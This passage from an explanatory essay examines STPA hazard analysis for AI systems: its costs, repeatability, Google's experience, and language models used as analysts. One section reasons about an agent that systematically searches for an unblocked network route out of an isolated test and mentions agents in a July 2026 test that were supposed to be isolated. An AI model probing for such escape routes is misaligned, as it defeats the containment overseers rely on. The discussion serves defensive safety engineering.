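It would be more practical to reuse the design of the cooling system comparison. Researchers could give several teams the documents for an AI product from before an incident, without revealing what happened, and ask each team to use a different method. They would need to choose obscure incidents, since most analysts already know how the Tempe crash happened. They should also include products that ran for years without trouble, to see how many false alarms each method produces. This would test whether STPA finds real hazards, but not whether a company would act on them.

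Companies do ignore warnings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026), an essay that applies lessons from past disasters to AI, describes how managers launched the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' repeated warnings that cold weather made a rocket failure more likely. The "AUC" in the title is the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model performs. Kroll and colleagues argue that good performance does not make a system safe. They recommend STAMP as a useful tool but also raise several of the main objections to it.

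### Working without probabilities

FMEA estimates likelihood, which STPA does not. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and start with the failure that has the highest.

The priority number, which is the product of three scores, can be misleading. A fatal failure that scores 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection has a priority of 60, the same as a minor nuisance that scores 3, 5 and 4. Raising the likelihood of the fatal failure from 2 to 3 increases its priority to 90. For a new learned component with no operating history, that change could be one person's guess. Qi and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to connect their hazards with a network of probabilities, and the figures in their published example are only illustrative.

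Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in arguing that the probability of an accident is unknowable. They warn that organisations multiply small, assumed probabilities of component failure and then ignore the danger because the result is so low. This is a good reason to distrust a single figure for the chance of a disaster, but a weaker reason to avoid measuring how often a particular error occurs under known conditions, such as the doorway network outputting "clear" when someone is standing there.

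One of Kroll and colleagues' own examples shows how a measured limit can help. Large internet companies often give a service an *error budget*. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, engineers can hold back new features. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works because managers commit to the limit before they are under pressure to launch.

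A company could use STPA to choose which errors to count and agree on a limit, or error budget, for each. The rail company might withdraw its doorway network after two false "clear" reports in a week, even if drivers prevented any injury. Kroll and colleagues distinguish error budgets, which allow some failures, from safety engineering, which aims to avoid the defined losses entirely. An error budget is therefore better suited to near misses than to deaths.

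### When an analysis looks like proof of safety

Kroll and colleagues argue that an analysis is valid only within the frame the analysts chose. They think a more detailed frame makes people more likely to mistake "passing a STAMP analysis" for having a safe system. They add that a period without problems does not prove safety either.

STPA produces requirements rather than a verdict, so it has no official pass mark, but regulators could create one. Some participants in the FAA evaluation wanted authorities to accept STPA as a way to show compliance, or even to make its results mandatory. If authorities did either, companies would have a reason to produce analyses that look complete, and finding an awkward new hazard could delay approval.

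Kroll and colleagues also discuss the sociologist Charles Perrow's concern that each added safeguard makes a system more complex and can create new accidents. They accept Leveson's reply that a safeguard can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. This is a good answer to the problem of safeguards that people add without considering the rest of the system, but it helps less if the model omits something, because the safeguard will pass a check against the same incomplete model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard avoids much of this difficulty. For example, the calendar agent that fills in a fixed template cannot mislead Bob about the purpose of a meeting.

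A company can also appoint someone to look for what the diagram leaves out. Kroll and colleagues recommend critics who question safety claims and trace possible routes to failure. They note that in experiments, devil's advocates had limited effect when they did not really disagree. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, adding a critic's name to an STPA may make the analysis look more trustworthy without improving it.

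### Goals given as examples

Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP must change for systems that developers specify "inductively rather than procedurally", by examples instead of rules. An analyst can criticise the written requirement for a door controller, but a neural network that detects pedestrians may have only a million labelled images as its specification. Nobody may have decided whether a person in a mascot costume should count as a pedestrian.

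STPA can partly avoid this problem because it starts from losses, not from the component's specification. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that shows why this helps. Its developers wanted to identify patients who needed extra care, but used past healthcare costs to represent need. Black patients in the United States had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were.

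Suppose the model selects patients with predicted costs above $6,000. Two equally ill patients have costs of $8,000 and $5,000, and the model predicts both perfectly. It passes any test against the cost records but selects only the first patient. In STPA, the unsafe control action "does not select a patient who needs extra care" exposes the mistake because it refers to need instead of cost. HAZOP is more likely to miss it, because a team that takes accurate cost prediction as the design intent will find no deviation.

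To use this entry in a test, the hospital must still measure need separately, for example by counting a patient's serious conditions. For a chatbot trained to give "good" answers, reviewers' examples may be the only measure available. An analyst can write constraints against particular harms, such as recommending a dangerous dose, but these cover only a small part of what the developers wanted the examples to teach.

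### Components that may have aims of their own

STPA could be less reliable if a component works against its controls, because an analysis that misses a few unsafe routes can protect well against accidents but poorly against a persistent search. Suppose there are 100 routes from a test environment to the internet, and the analysts have found and blocked 99. An agent that tries one route at random by mistake has a 1% chance of getting out. An agent that is looking for a way out and tries each route in turn will find the open one within 100 attempts.

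Kroll and colleagues would object to treating a component's adaptation to its safeguards as a danger from AI itself. They reject that framing and a focus on hypothetical future inventions, especially when it draws attention away from how parts of real systems interact. Their argument is about what deserves attention and does not show that such adaptation cannot happen, and the adaptation would itself be an interaction between parts of a system.

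An analyst can include this behaviour without deciding whether an agent has aims. The unsafe control action "connects to an outside server during an isolated test" is the same whether the agent is confused, trying to raise its score or pursuing some other goal. But the causes and remedies differ. A clearer instruction might stop a confused agent, while an agent that keeps searching for a route needs a barrier that does not depend on its cooperation. Physically disconnecting the test computers would block even the network routes that nobody had listed, but it would also prevent the agents from doing any work that required a connection. Someone would also have to check that the computers were disconnected, since the agents in the July 2026 test were supposed to be isolated too.

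## Cost, repeatability and language models as analysts

The more routes to harm an analyst tries to cover, the longer an STPA takes. The number of cases to check is roughly

$$N = A \times 4 \times C,$$

where $A$ is the number of control actions, 4 is the number of types of unsafe control action, and $C$ is the number of contexts. The train's door controller has two actions, "open" and "close". The three yes-or-no conditions used earlier (train stopped, level with the platform, emergency declared) give eight contexts, so there are 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 cases. Adding whether someone is in the doorway doubles this to 128. A rail company with 20 control actions and five such conditions would have 2,560. At three minutes each, checking them would take 128 hours, before anyone had written a loss scenario.

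Loss scenarios multiply the work again. In Graubohm and colleagues' driving study, for example, 12 unsafe control actions led to 103 scenarios.

### How analysts cut the work

Analysts can merge contexts that lead to the same answer. If the train is moving, "open" is unsafe whatever the other two conditions are, so one entry covers four of the eight contexts. "Open" is also unsafe when the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. If the designers allow the doors to open away from a platform in an emergency, the other three contexts are safe, so two entries cover all the unsafe contexts.

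Merging relies on the assumption that the omitted conditions don't matter. Suppose the train is on fire and rolling at walking pace because its brakes have failed. Staying inside may be more dangerous than stepping out, but the entry "opens while the train is moving" leaves out the fire and the low speed.

A team can also concentrate on one loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests checking each control action only for ways it could lead to the loss that most concerns the stakeholders. This reduces the work in the later steps, but the team still has to draw a detailed control diagram.

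Drawing fewer boxes reduces the amount of analysis but also hides some problems. If the rail company's diagram combines the product owner, the data team and the training team into one "development team", the analysis leaves out the messages between them. The analyst would then miss the problem of a data specification arriving after filming has finished.

Some of the extra time that STPA takes may be worthwhile. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared it with FMEA and fault tree analysis. Participants took 116 minutes on average with STPA, 94 with FMEA and 88 with fault trees. Their average recall, the share of the relevant items they found, was 44%, 33% and 23% respectively. Participants using STPA therefore took 23% longer than those using FMEA and found about 36% more. They still missed over half of the items, and a two-hour task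 gives little indication of how the time needed would compare on a large system.

### Google's pilot and later accounts

The most frequently repeated evidence that STPA is affordable is a pilot at Google, which Tim Falzone and John Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a Google service and found defects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites the pilot as proof that the method need not be expensive, and reports that finding these defects at the start would likely have prevented at least four other major incidents.

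Because the two engineers worked "part-time", it is unclear how much work the pilot took. It took two person-months if each worked one day a week, and five if each worked half-time. The claim about incidents is a judgement made afterwards by people with an interest in the method, since Falzone worked at Google and Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook. Someone who already knows about an outage can overestimate how clearly an earlier finding pointed to it.

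Google's later accounts give more detail about how the method helped. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article by Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss published by the computing association USENIX, gives an example. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running.) A program at Google monitors how much computing capacity each service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. The unsafe control action is reducing a quota below what the service needs.

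Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated new quotas, but less to the usage figures it received. In 2021, it received a figure that was too low for a critical service and, working as designed, calculated a quota far below the service's real needs. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone that a reduction was pending. Nobody intervened, and the service suffered a significant outage when the reduction took effect.

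The example shows why a delay helps only when there is feedback. It is weaker evidence that STPA prevents outages, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say clearly whether the quota program was analyzed before or after the 2021 incident. They say that Google has since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many systems. They report that each analysis takes "engineer-weeks" and that the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios in total, but not how many of these would have caused an outage.

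Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, goes further, claiming that his team at Google has prevented major incidents by using STPA during design, though the abstract gives no number. A speaker's biography in *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso) mentions five years of using STPA and CAST on dozens of critical internal systems. Continued use suggests that some engineers at Google find the methods worth their time. However, all these accounts come from Google staff, and their detailed example is a conventional program, not a learned component.

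The least time-consuming Google analysis on record took only about 50 person-hours. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, applied STPA to a programme that selects generative AI training materials for employees. Three people met for about an hour a week for four months. They found, for example, that divisions took part inconsistently, and recommended stronger support from leaders.

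Ram and Holthaus describe their analysis as accurate but "not exhaustive". Google's slides for a conference talk, published by USENIX (2025), describe the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. A manager who approves 50 hours expecting such a list will be disappointed. Google staff have adapted "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, according to Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

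### Would another team find the same things?

A low-cost analysis is less attractive if its results depend on who did it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines *repeatability* as whether different analysts reach the same results applying the same method to the same system. To measure it, researchers could have several analysts work separately and compare their unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. The paper leaves that study to others, but notes that control diagrams vary with the analyst's perspective and that every later step of an STPA depends on the diagram. Carlucci and co-authors expected such differences if another team repeated their analysis.

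The controlled experiment's recall figure shows how much two analysts could differ, although the experiment did not measure agreement. If each analyst independently found 44% of the relevant items, both would find 0.44² ≈ 19% of them, and at least one would find 1 − 0.56² ≈ 69%. Only 28% of the items on their combined list would appear on both lists. Real analysts would probably overlap more, because some hazards are easier to notice than others.

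By the same calculation, three such analysts would together find about 82% of the items, so a company could gain more from pooling several partial analyses than from asking which is correct. Pooling works less well if every analyst starts from the same diagram, because they would all miss any controller the diagram leaves out.

Analysts can also reduce the variation by following a common procedure. The study of self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration during operation, gives steps for deriving the control diagram from a standard model of such systems, and a minimum set of unsafe control actions and causes to consider. In that study, following the steps often meant returning to the source material to check details. Following the steps should make analyses more alike, but two teams that do so could still miss the same thing.

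### Language models as analysts

A language model can repeat an analysis many times at little cost, and much of STPA consists of checking a long list of control actions against the same four types of unsafe control action. An early example is the case study of STPA using ChatGPT by Qi, Zhao and co-authors, which first appeared in 2023.

The early trials had to settle how to grade the answers. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had reviewers grade every word of a response as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. The reviewers measured their agreement only after discussing their grades, which would tend to raise it. If one reviewer still thought a word was useful and the other considered it wrong, the study left that word out of its results. Those words deserve more attention, because an answer that convinces one reviewer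 but that another considers wrong is the kind most likely to get into a finished analysis.

By 2025, researchers were building tools around language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues released free software that automates parts of STPA (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). They tested it on STPAs that engineers and researchers had written for real systems and reported high accuracy. Such a comparison shows whether a model can reproduce an existing analysis, but not whether it would notice a hazard that the original analysts missed. Hong, Timperley and Kästner also found language models effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions, and Carlucci and co-authors used one to draft loss scenarios.

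Mylius argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA suits this division of labour because it breaks the work into small tasks and leaves a record that people can check. He also cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who concluded that engineers should treat safety arguments written by language models as experimental until research shows they are valid.

### One system, five models

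The most extensive measurements come from *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Samuel Tetteh and three co-authors (July 2026). In their tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates four slots for every control action, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply.

Tetteh and colleagues gave five models the same descriptions of three systems: a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. The number of control actions in the table is inferred by dividing the average number of slots by four.

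| Model | Average slots per system | Implied control actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 |

Because the program fixes the number of slots per action, the fourfold difference must come from the control structures. The models' structures had different numbers of controllers and actions for the same system, and human analyses vary for the same reason. A longer list may contain more real hazards or may just divide the same ones more finely, and Tetteh and colleagues did not ask safety engineers to judge which.

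Repeating the analysis with the same model gave steadier results. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the count over three runs was at most 12% of the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced identical counts every time. A model with consistent counts could still leave out the same controller in every run.

Even counting agreements between models is difficult. The tool first compared the labels each model gave its entries, and it reported 100% disagreement when the models used different names for the same controller. A later version compares words. After minor words such as "in" are removed, the entries "Controller closes doors while passenger stands in doorway" and "System shuts doors on person in doorway" share two of nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.22. The tool requires more than 0.4 for a match, so it would count this one hazard as two. When Tetteh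 and colleagues compared meanings instead, the match rates rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. Anyone measuring agreement between human teams would face the same problem, and could report high or low agreement depending on how they matched the entries.

Tetteh and colleagues spent only tens of dollars on all their model calls, but the amount of work left for people depends heavily on the model. If an engineer needs five minutes to check each entry, Claude Sonnet 4's average list would take about 15 hours to review and GPT-4o's would take under four. The shorter review is not necessarily better, because the engineer can't correct entries that the model left out.

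### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the class of tools that includes their own. The controllers include the model, the validation checks, the export gate, the engineer and a program that compares the results of several models. The comparison program's unsafe control action is to report disagreement when the results differ only in names, which was a fault in the original tool. Other hazards are that the model changes between runs without anyone noticing, or that someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis.

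From these hazards they derived eight principles for running the tool. For example, it must record every model call, identify the exact model version, withhold reports that fail validation, and treat the system description as untrusted. The other 21 principles govern what the model writes. It must not invent standards, and it must make constraints measurable, name who is responsible for each one, and disclose what the analysis does not cover. The paper presents all 29 principles as products of the STPA, but shows how the hazards led to the principles only for the first eight.

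To check the derivation, Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse a description of itself and searched the results for keywords matching each principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight operating principles and 18 of the 21 writing principles. GPT-4o and its smaller version covered three operating principles and 12 writing principles. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that a capable model can recover the principles from the tool's design alone.

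That conclusion is too strong, because the models' instructions contained all 29 principles, and seven of the eight operating principles are instructions to raise a matching unsafe control action. The same search found almost no matches when the models analysed a braking system, so they were not simply copying their instructions. But every reported run of the stronger pair included the principles, so we can't tell what those models would have found without them. The weaker pair did better without any principles, covering an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, compared with 3.0 when it had the full set.

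A separate experiment tested whether the principles improve the model's behaviour. It used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or omitted types of unsafe control action, and each response received a score from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The average score was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 writing principles. Adding the eight operating principles had no significant effect, which is unsurprising because they govern logs and exports that a single response does not involve.

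The large improvement supports giving a model specific instructions for safety analysis, but it does not show that the model finds more real hazards. The requests tested for mistakes that the principles explicitly prohibit, and the researchers themselves judged what counted as safe. They acknowledge that independent scoring by practising safety engineers is the most important check still missing.

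In the tool's analysis of itself, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable. Some of the tool's control actions, such as overriding the export gate, have no obvious duration, so a careful analyst would probably have rejected "stops too soon or lasts too long" for at least a few of them. Requiring an answer in every slot prevents omissions, but it may also lead a model to invent hazards.

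### Keeping an analysis up to date

If a company replaces the model behind its coding agent every two months, a five-month STPA like Google's pilot will describe a model two versions old by the time it is finished. Every model in the comparison above has also been superseded.

The company can reuse part of the analysis when it replaces the model. The losses and hazards stay the same, and so do the unsafe control actions if the new model has the same tools and permissions. Suppose the analysis has 60 unsafe control actions and 200 loss scenarios, of which 70 depend on what the model can do. After a routine replacement, the team would recheck those 70, which would take about 18 hours at 15 minutes each. If the new agent could also send email, the team would add that control action and check it for the four types of unsafe control action. The control diagram helps the team find the entries to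 recheck.

The diagram is less helpful when the model gains an ability that nobody planned. No box or arrow changes, but a scenario that the team dismissed as impossible may now be realistic. The team therefore needs to keep a record of rejected scenarios and the reasons for rejecting them, and check those reasons against each new model.

A language model could redo the whole analysis overnight, but the model may also have changed since the last run. Tetteh and colleagues warn that providers can alter a hosted model without notice. Their tool records enough about each run for someone to detect many such changes afterwards, but it cannot prevent them.

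Suppose the January analysis of an agent lists 240 unsafe control actions and the June analysis lists 300. The increase could come from changes to the agent, a different analyst model, or chance. An engineer could test this by giving the January description to the June analyst model. If that run lists 296, the change of analyst explains most of the increase. The remaining difference of four is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 17 when Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly analysed Tetteh and colleagues' tool. The engineer would still have to compare the entries, because two lists of almost the same length can contain different unsafe control actions.
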